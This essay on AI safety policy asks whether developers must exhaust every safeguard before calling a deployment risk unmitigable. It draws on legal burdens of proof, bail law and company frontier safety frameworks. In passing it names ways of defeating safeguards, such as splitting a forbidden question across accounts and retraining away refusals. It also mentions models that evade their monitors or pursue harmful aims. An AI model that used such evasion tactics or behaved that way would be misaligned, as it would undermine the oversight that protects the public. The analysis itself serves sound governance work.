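# Must an AI developer exhaust every mitigation before declaring a deployment risk unmitigable?

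## What it means to call a deployment risk unmitigable, and who has to prove it

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents, usually called safety frameworks, that set out when they will release or withhold a model that could help someone cause mass harm. Each framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for, the protections it adds when a model has them, and the people who decide whether those protections are good enough. Sometimes these people decide that the protections are inadequate. It then matters how hard the company, or an outside body reviewing its decision, must look for better protections before concluding that none would be enough, and who loses the argument if the evidence is weak.

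METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR (2025) found that twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. All twelve policies describe protections for released models, and nine give conditions under which the company will stop a planned release.

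### From a dangerous ability to a residual risk

Under most frameworks, the company first works out a threat model, a plausible path from the AI model to a catastrophe. The most common threat models involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The company then uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework's requirements for safeguards apply. A typical example is OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, which METR quotes. A model reaches it if it can give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 already gave them. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a model that declines to answer may still have the knowledge, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

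Crossing the threshold does not yet decide anything about release. In the second stage, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by an industry body of AI developers, the company applies mitigations and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A mitigation, or safeguard, is any measure that lowers the risk of a deployment. The Forum sorts them into five kinds:

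- measures that keep knowledge out of the model, chiefly by removing documents from its training data;
- training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests;
- filters and monitoring that catch dangerous questions and answers while people use the model;
- control over who gets access, and to which functions;
- help for outside defences, such as the screening of DNA orders.

Each mitigation has known weaknesses. A few dozen harmful examples can undo refusal training. Filters miss a dangerous request when the user breaks it into innocent-looking steps or spreads it over several accounts. Removing all the biology an attacker could use would also ruin the model for vaccine research. Developers therefore layer these measures.

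Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the layers of safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes early attempts to estimate it by modeling how much the safeguards together lower risk compared with having none. These estimates use test data on how much effort it takes to break the safeguards, and experts' guesses about how many attackers there might be and how hard they would try. Because those guesses are uncertain, two competent teams could look at the same safeguards and disagree about the residual risk. Some developers set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

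The last term, "deployment option", means the way a company makes a model available. The company can publish the weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), so that anyone can download, run and alter a copy. It can offer general release, which lets the public use the model through the company's own servers. It can also restrict access to vetted users or keep the model for internal use only. The choice matters because, as METR notes, deployment mitigations work only while the developer holds the weights. A filter on the company's server doesn't affect copies run elsewhere, and although responsible users may install their own filters, attackers will not.

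### Unmitigated and unmitigable

In a hypothetical case, a developer has trained a model that, without safeguards, could guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. The developer teaches the model to refuse, adds filters and hires outside testers. The testers fail to get past these safeguards for weeks, until one team splits a forbidden question into harmless pieces, sends them from several accounts and assembles a partial answer. The biologists who read it disagree about whether it would have helped a novice. The developer is considering three deployment options: open weights, general release, and access for vetted institutions (laboratories and health agencies whose identity it has checked and whose use it logs).

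Someone at the developer might now report that the risk "cannot be mitigated", which could mean either of two things. It could mean that the risk is unmitigated, meaning that nobody has shown that the present safeguards reduce it to an acceptable level. The tests in the example support that finding for general release. It could also mean that the risk is unmitigable, meaning that no available safeguard could reduce it to an acceptable level. The tests don't support that finding, because the testers tried only one set of safeguards and found one gap in it.

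For a given deployment option, let *S* be the set of all available combinations of safeguards, *r*(*s*) the residual risk under combination *s*, and *a* the highest acceptable risk. The risk is unmitigable for that option if *r*(*s*) > *a* for every *s* in *S*. It is unmitigated if nobody has yet shown that *r*(*s*) ≤ *a* for the combination in place. Because unmitigability is a claim about every combination in *S*, finding one that reduces the risk to an acceptable level refutes it, while finding one that doesn't does very little to establish it.

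A developer can sometimes show that a risk is unmitigable without testing every safeguard, because one argument can rule out a whole class of them. If the example model's weights are published, server-side filters, account monitoring and identity checks all fail, since they work only when users reach the model through the developer. Refusal training remains in the published weights, but a modest amount of retraining removes it. The remaining option is to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model, and here the finding depends on which mitigations count as "available". If the developer must consider training a new model without the relevant biology, the risk might be mitigable, though the new model would be less useful. If the question concerns only the existing model, the risk is very probably unmitigable for open weights.

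The same risk can be easier to mitigate when the users are vetted institutions. The developer knows who they are, can limit how many accounts each one holds, and can cut off a laboratory that starts asking odd questions. The set *S* is larger because the developer has kept more control. A claim that a risk is unmitigable is therefore incomplete unless it names the deployment option. Meta's framework includes this qualification in its most severe category, which METR quotes as covering a risk that "cannot be mitigated in the proposed deployment context". The finding also depends on when it is made. In the same collection, Microsoft commits to pausing when it meets a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, until mitigation practices catch up.

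### Presumptions, burdens and standards of proof

In the example, the developer has to act on inconclusive tests. Lawyers have long had to decide cases on inconclusive evidence, and their terms for this are more precise than those AI developers commonly use.

A presumption is the outcome a rule prescribes unless someone brings enough evidence against it. Who must bring evidence, and how much, depends on two duties that are both commonly called "the burden of proof". The burden of production is the duty to bring some evidence for the decision-maker to weigh, and the burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker. A party can meet the first and still fail the second. In the Minnesota Rules of Evidence, *Rule 301. Presumptions in General in Civil Actions and Proceedings* equates the burden of persuasion with "the risk of nonpersuasion". The party that carries this burden loses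 if the decision-maker ends up unsure.

The standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence must be. In an ordinary American civil case, the standard is "more likely than not". "Clear and convincing" is stricter, and "beyond reasonable doubt", which criminal convictions require, is stricter still. The stricter the standard, the more it matters who carries the burden. Suppose, for illustration, that "clear and convincing" means a probability of at least 75 percent, and that a reviewer puts the chance that the example's safeguards suffice at 60 percent. The developer loses if it must prove that they suffice, but the opponents of release also lose if they must prove that the safeguards don't suffice, because the chance of that is only 40 percent. Whoever carries the burden loses whenever the reviewer's estimate is between 25 and 75 percent. Under "more likely than not", the burden decides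 the case only when the estimate is exactly 50 percent.

Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, sets out the general American rule on how a presumption affects these burdens. Unless a federal statute or another of the rules provides otherwise, the party opposing a presumption must produce evidence to rebut it, but the burden of persuasion stays with whoever had it at the start. A presumption in this default form is therefore weaker than the word suggests.

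### Presumptive rules and burden-shifting rules

Rules for deciding under uncertainty come in two designs, and debates over AI release tend to slide from one to the other.

A presumptive rule fixes the result when evidence is missing or evenly balanced. In the example, the rule might be that a model over the biology threshold stays unreleased unless the evidence shows that its safeguards suffice. This version places the burden of persuasion on the developer, which goes further than Rule 301. The rule is complete without specifying who speaks first or who must answer whom.

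Under a burden-shifting rule, once one side makes its case, the other must respond with a case of its own. A version for the example could have three steps. First, the reviewer shows that the model crosses the threshold. Second, the developer must propose safeguards for the option it wants, with some evidence that they work. Third, if the developer does so, the reviewer must show a specific way the safeguards fail to keep the risk down. If the reviewer can't, the release goes ahead.

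We can apply both to the example. We assume that the developer has good evidence for its vetted-access plan, because giving a handful of institutions one verified account each leaves little room to split questions between accounts.

| Deployment option | Presumptive rule | Burden-shifting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Withhold. There is no evidence for safeguards that survive publication. | Withhold. The developer has nothing to offer at the second step. |
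| General release | Withhold. The evidence is inconclusive. | Release. The reviewer cannot show that the partial answer would help a novice. |
| Vetted institutions | Release. The evidence for the safeguards is convincing. | Release. The reviewer has no specific failure to point to. |

The rules give different results for general release, even though everyone agrees on the facts, including that the biologists disagree. That disagreement counts against the developer under the presumptive rule but against the reviewer under the burden-shifting rule, because the reviewer had to prove a failure at the last step and could not.

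The difference comes from who bears the burden of persuasion at the last step, and a drafter could easily change that. If the reviewer only had to raise a doubt at the third step, and the developer then had to dispel it, the two rules would give the same result in all three rows. Another difference bears more directly on search. A presumptive rule can operate without any search, because the model stays in if the developer fails to show that its safeguards suffice. A burden-shifting rule produces a search but also limits it, because each side has to answer only what the other has put forward, so a safeguard that nobody names does not count.

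### How bail law handles "no condition or combination of conditions"

American bail law has a close counterpart to a finding of unmitigability. When federal prosecutors charge someone with a crime, a judge has to decide whether to release that person before trial. The governing text is section 3142 of title 18, which dates from the Bail Reform Act of 1984 and is now in the United States Code chapter *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024). The judge first considers release on a simple promise to appear. If that would not reasonably assure the person's appearance and the safety of others, the judge considers conditions of release, such as a curfew, a supervisor, travel limits, surrender of firearms and a bond. The list ends with any other condition that is reasonably necessary. As a last resort, subsection (e) requires detention if the judge finds that "no condition or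 combination of conditions will reasonably assure" appearance and safety.

That claim has the same form as *r*(*s*) > *a* for every *s* in *S*. The drafters made it workable by requiring only reasonable assurance, so the judge need not rule out every remote possibility. They also let the judge reopen the hearing before trial if new information emerges that is material to whether suitable conditions exist.

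The United States Code adds a rebuttable presumption for some defendants. If there is probable cause to believe that a defendant committed one of the listed offences, which include major drug crimes and certain terrorism offences, the judge must presume that no condition or combination of conditions will be enough. The law therefore presumes from the type of case that the risk is unmitigable. In one of the early appeals under the Act, the issue was whether the defendant then has to prove the contrary.

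A magistrate ordered Mark Jessup detained after his arrest over a cocaine sale. The government argued that the presumption moved the burden of persuasion to him. In *United States of America, Appellee, v. Mark Jessup, Defendant, Appellant*, Breyer (1985), writing for a federal appeals court, held that only the burden of production moves. He was reluctant to read ambiguous language as requiring confinement when the evidence is indeterminate. The Senate committee's report on the Act referred to defendants coming forward with evidence, which is the traditional language of production. Congress had also shown that it knew how to shift the burden of persuasion, because a neighbouring section on people already convicted requires clear and convincing evidence from the defendant.

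The government replied that, on the prevailing theory, a presumption that shifts only the burden of production is a "bursting bubble", which disappears as soon as the other side offers any contrary evidence. Every defendant can offer something, so the presumption would achieve almost nothing. Breyer accepted that Congress wanted the presumption to have a real effect and took a middle position. The presumption stays in the case after the defendant offers contrary evidence, as one factor among several, so that the judge keeps in mind what Congress had found about drug defendants in general. A second appeals court followed him in *U.S. v. Hare*.

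The objection applies at least as strongly to AI. A developer can always produce some test that its model passed, so a presumption that disappeared at the first favourable test report would be of little use to a reviewer.

Congress also had only modest evidence about drug offenders in general. Figures from ten court districts suggested that they accounted for about a sixth of the crimes charged and about half of the people who jumped bail, so they fled at roughly five times the rate of everyone else. Jessup objected that nobody claimed most drug defendants flee. Breyer replied that a presumption needs less support in a preliminary hearing, where decisions must come quickly and the aim is not to punish, than in a criminal trial. By the same reasoning, a capability threshold could support a presumption against release if crossing it markedly raised the odds of harm, even if nobody had shown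 that harm was probable.

The magistrate's reasoning also shows what "available" can mean. He thought at first that a $25,000 bond might be enough to hold Jessup to his promise, but Jessup could not raise the money, and the magistrate concluded that nothing else would do. The Act forbids a judge to use a financial condition to detain someone. Breyer nonetheless upheld the order, relying on the Senate report's explanation that if the defendant cannot meet the only condition that would work, no available condition will assure his return. So a safeguard that existed in principle but was out of reach did not prevent the finding. For AI, this would mean that a filter nobody yet knows how to build does not make a risk mitigable today. A claim that a safeguard costs too much is harder for a court to check than whether a man has $25,000, because the developer making it is partly describing its own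 priorities.

If a reviewer applied the whole bail rule to the example, general release would go ahead, which may surprise people who hear "presumed unmitigable" as a strict test. The model crosses the threshold, so the reviewer presumes that no combination of safeguards suffices. The developer meets its burden of production by handing over its inconclusive test reports. The reviewer weighs everything, including the general danger of such models, and remains unsure. That doubt favors release because the burden of persuasion stayed with the side that wants to withhold the model. The standard of proof would also favor release, because the United States Code requires clear and convincing evidence for the facts behind a finding that no conditions will keep others safe.

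The structure of the bail rule transfers well to AI, but its allocation of the burden of proof needs a separate justification. Bail law protects unconvicted people from being jailed, and Breyer put the severity of detention first among his reasons. A company waiting to sell a product has a weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt, and the people whom a released weapon would harm have no part in the decision.

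### Searching before saying no, and searching before saying yes

A search duty is an obligation to look for further mitigations before making a decision. A demand to "consider every mitigation first" has opposite effects depending on which decision it delays.

A duty to look for mitigations before refusing a release makes it harder to refuse one. Before refusing general release of the example model, the reviewer would have to ask whether linking accounts by payment details or filtering biology questions more strictly might close the gap the testers found. The strongest form of this duty, the exhaustion rule, would require the reviewer to consider every possible mitigation first. A different duty, meant to protect the public, would require the developer to look for further safeguards before release, perhaps even when it believes the present ones suffice. Someone can have either duty, both,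 or neither.

Bail law imposes the first duty by requiring the judge to hold a hearing on whether any conditions would suffice before ordering detention. It comes close to excluding the second, because the United States Code tells the judge to impose the least restrictive conditions that give reasonable assurance, which leaves no reason to add to a sufficient set. Judges hearing child-abduction cases under the 1980 Hague Convention face a version of the first duty when they consider refusing to send a child back into danger. For AI models, the second duty deserves at least as much attention, since a developer that wrongly approves a deployment may be unable to reverse it; it can withdraw a model from its servers but cannot recall published weights.

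Searching for mitigations also takes time, so any duty to search has to settle what happens in the meantime. Under the United States Code, a defendant stays in custody if either side asks to postpone the detention hearing, and without good cause the defence gets at most five days and the government at most three. The restriction stays in place during the search, and the search has a deadline. Keeping an unreleased model unreleased while the reviewer searches does the public little harm beyond the delay. If the model is already in public use, a duty to search before declaring the risk unmitigable leaves the public exposed until the search ends, unless the developer suspends access in the meantime.

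## What company frameworks require before a model is withheld

None of the main company frameworks requires a developer to examine every possible safeguard, or to conclude that none could work, before withholding a model. Under most of them, once a model crosses a capability threshold, the company withholds it until someone shows that the safeguards are good enough, so an unmitigated risk is sufficient reason to withhold it. Anthropic's current policy instead leaves the decision, for most dangerous abilities, to two executives who weigh risks against benefits. Meta's policy contains the words "cannot be mitigated", but they apply mainly to whether Meta may continue developing a model. Meta can withhold a release without finding that the risk cannot be mitigated.

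The companies wrote these documents themselves and amend them often. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since September 2023. METR's December 2025 survey is out of date for two of the largest developers, because Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and Meta rewrote its own in April.

### What puts a release on hold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at "High" significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, with severe harm defined as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at "Critical" opens a qualitatively new route to such harm. In biology, a model reaches High if it can help a novice make a known weapon, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly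 dangerous new one or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention.

OpenAI does not deploy a model at High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. At Critical, it requires such safeguards during development as well. For self-improvement at High, however, the detailed guidelines require only security controls, with no safeguards specific to release.

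Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced its 2025 framework in April 2026, has a similar default. Meta tests a model before adding safeguards and rates its risk "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical". The rating is high if deploying the model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario (a described path to a catastrophe). Meta releases such a model only if mitigations are "defined, implemented and validated" and reduce the risk to moderate.

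Meta's cybersecurity rules can hold back a deployment before testing is finished. The first tests are simple "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model gets ten attempts to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. If the model succeeds on at least 75 percent of the exercises in any category, Meta provisionally rates its risk as high and does not deploy it until the company has run harder, more realistic tests.

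Meta treats doubt in much the same way when it tests whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it. A model meets the threshold if it shows this ability or if testers cannot rule it out with reasonable confidence.

The 2025 editions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also require a safety case before the general release of some models. When a model reaches a misuse-related capability threshold, which the framework calls a critical capability level, the company develops safeguards and a safety case. It can release the model generally only after a corporate governance body has judged the safety case adequate.

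### What "sufficiently minimize" demands

OpenAI's framework describes a procedure for applying the phrase and attaches no number to it. Staff list the plausible ways severe harm could occur in the proposed deployment and match each one with safeguards. They then choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and set a pass mark. The results go into a Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of the residual risk and any notable limitations of the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company, reads the report and decides whether it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient.

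For misuse, OpenAI adds a test of completeness. The company can establish sufficiency by showing that one or more of three claims deals with each of the "plausible known vectors" of severe harm:

- users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, because it refuses and resists attempts to get around the refusal;
- monitoring stops or catches malicious users before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale;
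- the people who have access will not use the model to cause the harm.

OpenAI's test requires at least one of the claims to hold for every plausible known route to severe harm, so it calls for a thorough search for threats. The earlier definition of an unmitigable risk instead requires a thorough search through safeguards, because it covers every combination in *S*. If staff overlook an attack, they may approve a release they should have refused. If they overlook a safeguard, the model is withheld longer than necessary, but they are still right that the present safeguards are insufficient.

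In the earlier example of the biology model, splitting a question between accounts is now a known way around the safeguards. The model fails the test for general release unless the developer can show that its monitoring catches this method or that the partial answer is too weak to matter. The developer does not have to determine whether an untried filter would have blocked it.

The same two-word standard applies at High and Critical, but at different times. At High, OpenAI must meet the standard before deployment. In cybersecurity, it must also guard against a misaligned model, one that pursues harmful aims of its own, before large-scale internal use. At Critical, the standard applies during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The 2025 text does not specify which safeguards would meet the standard at Critical. For all three kinds of ability, OpenAI must "halt further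 development" until it has specified them.

OpenAI's framework requires work to stop at the Critical level if there is no written standard for safeguards, even if nobody has tried a safeguard and seen it fail. Of the provisions in these frameworks, this is the furthest from requiring a developer to exhaust every mitigation. Its weakness is that OpenAI writes the standard itself, and the 2025 text does not say how demanding the standard must be.

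Meta goes further than OpenAI in giving figures for what counts as sufficient. If a model crosses the high threshold in chemistry or biology, Meta requires "strong additional evidence" that its safeguards withstand attack. As an example, it cites BioTIER, a set of test questions whose answers could support the development of biological weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time in ordinary use, and at least 40 percent under a typical range of attacks.

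Figures like these make the finding easier to check, but 40 percent is a low bar. If an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting an unsafe answer on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent. Real attempts are not independent, an unsafe answer may be of little practical use, and Meta says it may raise the figure for more capable models or riskier deployments. Even so, a rule that sounds strict ("only if validated") can be lenient in practice if the pass mark is low.

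### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI was replacing its framework in the second half of 2026. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewrite followed a finding that Astra, a model then in development, was near the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had largely drawn up in 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

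In the 2025 text of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged under the existing framework that the model had reached that level. No successor to the framework appears to have come out by mid-November.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, suggests where the rewrite is heading. In it, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

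OpenAI's further post of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, sets out protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. In *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised the post as saying that a safety-case process will require stronger evidence of a model's alignment throughout training and will slow releases. If the new framework adopts these ideas, OpenAI will have to provide its evidence earlier and more often. Nothing in the published statements suggests that it would have to look for more safeguards before stopping.

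### Anthropic's commitments and its recommendations

Much of the strictest language in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4, effective 8 July) does not bind Anthropic. For each capability threshold, one column of a table describes what Anthropic itself plans to do, and another describes what the whole industry should do. Anthropic states that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the industry column. Until February 2026, the company had a firmer rule, under which it would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

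The industry column contains a demanding standard for a model that could help people with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A developer "should make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. This will probably require a strong case that users cannot reliably get around the safeguards for long. The inconclusive tests in the earlier example would not support that argument for general release.

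For the same threshold, Anthropic plans to keep its own protections at least as strong as they are now. These include filters, access controls for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and security against theft. The company also expects to meet the industry standard but doesn't guarantee it. If a developer kept its filters as strong as it promised but discovered that attackers could defeat them, it would have met its commitment without having the strong argument recommended to the industry.

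Anthropic has also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must assess the risk that remains after mitigation for each threat. It must also explain whether the company believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy. The policy does not specify what they should decide if they remain unsure.

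Anthropic publishes the reports on its own schedule, so they are not a condition of each release either. When it deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out planned improvements to safeguards. Anthropic describes these as public goals "rather than hard commitments". It will grade its progress on them in public, but missing one does not delay a model's release.

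The policy does commit Anthropic to delay in some cases, depending on what its competitors are doing. Both binding delay clauses apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Under one clause, Anthropic must delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer has a significant lead. Under the other, it must match the protections of careful competitors and delay until it does.

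A model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would not trigger either clause unless it was also highly capable in this sense. Anthropic could still withhold it. When the company clarified the policy in April, it noted that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). This lets cautious executives act on weak evidence without requiring others to do so.

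### "Cannot be mitigated" in Meta's framework

Of these frameworks, Meta's wording comes closest to making unmitigability a formal finding. A model reaches Meta's critical level if further development could itself substantially contribute to a threat scenario. It also reaches that level if deployment could "uniquely enable" such a scenario, with the model as an essential controlling factor, and the risk "cannot be mitigated in the proposed deployment context". In either case, Meta restricts access to the weights, and it continues development only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels.

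The rest of Meta's framework does not require the company to prove a risk unmitigable before withholding a release, although this passage could be read that way. A model that would be an essential factor in a catastrophe would also be a material factor, which is how Meta defines a substantial contribution. Such a model is therefore at least high risk, and Meta may not release a high-risk model until it has validated the mitigations. If Meta's reviewers cannot tell whether a better safeguard might exist, the model stays at high and unreleased. A finding that the risk cannot be mitigated affects whether work on the model may continue.

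Meta also uses "cannot" more broadly than usual, to include new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity the company "cannot adequately characterize or bound with current methods". A risk that nobody can measure is unmitigated, since nobody can show that the safeguards reduce it far enough, but it may or may not be unmitigable. Meta blurs this distinction by putting unmitigated and unmitigable risks in one category, but the effect is cautious because the company treats ignorance about a risk as a reason to restrict the model.

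Meta changed the consequences of the finding between the two editions. In 2025 the critical level carried the instruction "Stop" and the high level "Do not release". In 2026 these became "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". According to the change log, Meta can now proceed at every level once validated mitigations have reduced the risk to moderate.

At the critical level, the new text appears to contradict itself, because it describes a risk that cannot be mitigated and then permits deployment if mitigations are sufficient. The two statements are consistent if Meta can change the deployment option, for example by keeping the weights on its own servers instead of publishing them as planned, or if someone later invents a better safeguard. On this reading, "cannot be mitigated" means that Meta cannot currently mitigate the risk in the form of release it has proposed.

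The 2026 edition of Meta's framework gives softer instructions, but it also lowers the main threshold for a high or critical rating from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute to", so more models should fall under the restrictions. Whether the change makes releases safer depends on how strictly Meta validates its mitigations.

Microsoft commits to pausing if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk. This commitment, which METR's survey also quotes, gives more support to an exhaustion rule. If it is read literally, a team that still hoped to build a better filter could say that the condition was not yet met. But the pause is to last until mitigation practices catch up, which suggests that Microsoft means risks it cannot mitigate with its present methods. Even the literal reading does not require a team to try every safeguard before pausing.

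### What the frameworks say about looking for more safeguards

The frameworks do call for some search for alternatives, mostly after a company has found its safeguards inadequate. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment if it is confident in the safeguards, or request more testing of them. If it finds them insufficient, it can recommend a different form of deployment, or additional or more effective safeguards that would be enough. In the earlier example, the group could reject general release and suggest access for vetted institutions. The model remains unreleased while the developer works on the suggestion.

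OpenAI also asks the group to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk. This resembles the bail judge's duty to choose the least restrictive conditions that will work. But the judge has to consider conditions before ordering detention, while OpenAI's group can find the safeguards insufficient before considering how to fix them.

These provisions are written as if some safeguard will work. OpenAI's list of options does not include a finding that no safeguard would be enough. Neither does Meta's, which lets executives request more tests or information, require additional mitigations, or approve the model. If no safeguard works, the model goes through more rounds of review and stays unreleased. Neither framework sets a deadline or limits the number of rounds. A long search delays the release, which gives the developer a reason to search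 efficiently or give up.

Meta comes closest to requiring a record of the search for mitigations. When it releases a frontier model, it publishes a preparedness report explaining how it chose which mitigations to consider and how it judged them adequate. Outsiders could use the report to spot an obvious omission. Meta does not have to publish this explanation for a model it withholds, so outsiders may never learn which safeguards it tried or why it gave up on them. For models with dangerous cyber abilities, Meta also commits to considering access for defenders, such as major software providers, and to retesting the model with measures such as identity checks and strict limits on use.

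The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's framework said that if readily available mitigations were insufficient for a model's risks, the company's response might include putting deployment or further development on hold until adequate ones could be applied. A developer following this wording could stop after checking the mitigations readily available, without having to work out what years of research might produce.

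In one clause, Anthropic takes on a limited duty to adopt safeguards that already exist elsewhere. If it has strong evidence that a competitor's mitigation is significantly better than its own, and it could implement the same mitigation at comparable or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to match the competitor's performance. It need not delay a release in the meantime. Unlike an exhaustion rule, the clause specifies which safeguards count and how much a developer must spend on them. It is meant to improve the protection of models that Anthropic is already developing or deploying, so it does not make withholding a model harder.

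Anthropic also plans research into unconventional ways of protecting its systems against the best-resourced attackers, and had launched the first of these projects by April 2026. This research may eventually make an unmitigable risk mitigable, but the policy does not require Anthropic to wait for the results before withholding a model.

### Who decides when the safeguards fall short

In each case, the developer must convince an executive of the same company. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which under the framework includes "accepting any residual risks". The leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without the group's participation. A board committee reviews decisions, and the board can reverse them.

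The chief executive's final say over deployment is in tension with the rule against deploying a High model before the risk is sufficiently minimized. That power may cover only the modest risk that remains once the safeguards have met the standard, or it may let the chief executive go ahead after the group has found them insufficient. OpenAI's categorical statements about deployment support the first reading, and its description of who has the final say supports the second. A developer that wanted a firm presumption against deployment would have to say explicitly that the chief executive cannot waive it.

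At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk rating, and either of them can decide whether the mitigations are adequate, but the Chief AI Officer must approve deployment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company. The board and the trust must also approve the Risk Report if a comparison with competitors is a major part of the case for going ahead.

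Outsiders have a smaller role. OpenAI uses independent testers when it thinks a deployment warrants them and suitable testers are available. Anthropic must obtain an external review if the trust requests one, or if a report on a highly capable model leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers can publish their disagreements and recommend further ways to reduce the risk, but they cannot stop a release.

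The presumption is also weaker once a model is in use. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard is not working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to stop access during the review, so an existing model could stay available despite doubts that would keep a new one off the market.

### The frameworks compared

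The Google DeepMind entries describe the 2025 text of its framework. The row on general release shows how each framework applies to the biology model in the earlier example.

| | OpenAI (2025) | Meta (2026) | Google DeepMind (2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High or Critical ability | High or critical risk before mitigation | Critical capability level | Several capability thresholds; delay clauses only for highly capable models |
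| Default | No deployment at High until safeguards suffice; at Critical, development halts too | No deployment until validated mitigations bring risk to moderate | No general release until the safety case is adequate | Keep current protections and weigh risks against benefits |
| Who shows what to whom | Staff show the Safety Advisory Group that safeguards suffice; the chief executive decides | Staff show senior executives that mitigations work | Developers present a safety case to a governance body | Experts present a risk assessment to the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
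| Search for further safeguards | The group suggests other safeguards or forms of deployment after a negative finding | Executives may require more mitigations; release reports explain how Meta chose them | Refers to readily available mitigations | Effort to match a competitor's better safeguard at comparable cost |
| After a shortfall | Retest, change the deployment or strengthen safeguards | Retest or add mitigations | Possible hold until mitigations are adequate | Executives decide; delay is mandatory only in specified cases |
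| General release in the example | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold | Left to judgement |
| Type of rule | Presumptive | Presumptive | Presumptive | Mixed, mostly open judgement |

OpenAI's framework is presumptive because it rules out deployment "until" the safeguards are sufficient, and its advisory group must be confident before recommending release. The best argument for calling it mixed is that the chief executive can accept residual risk. Meta's "only if" has the same effect as OpenAI's "until", and its provisional cyber rating extends the presumption to cases where testing is incomplete. Google DeepMind's framework is also presumptive because it allows release only after a favourable judgement on the safety case.

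In a few cases, Anthropic's policy makes delay the default, requiring it until there is a strong argument for safety. Elsewhere the policy requires Anthropic to maintain protections, investigate risks and explain its reasoning, without assigning the burden of persuasion to anyone.

Under the presumptive frameworks, testers first show that the model is dangerous, and the developer then answers with safeguards. Unlike under a burden-shifting rule, the burden does not then move back to the reviewer. OpenAI's advisory group does not have to prove that an attack would succeed or that a partial answer would help a novice. If the group is unsure, it can ask for more evidence, which the developer must supply before the group recommends release.

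## What international commitments and AI laws require

Many companies wrote their safety frameworks to keep a promise they made to governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to set limits on risk and not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations "cannot" keep the risk within those limits. The European Union, California and New York have since adopted laws on the same subject. Neither the promise nor the laws require a developer to show that every mitigation would fail before it withholds a model. They differ in how much a developer must show before it releases a model and how much a regulator must show to stop the release.

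### Two meanings of "cannot" in the Seoul commitments

The UK government published the voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024, and more companies have joined since. ITPro listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the first signatories. Each company agrees to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". In the extreme, it agrees not to develop or deploy a model "at all, if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds".

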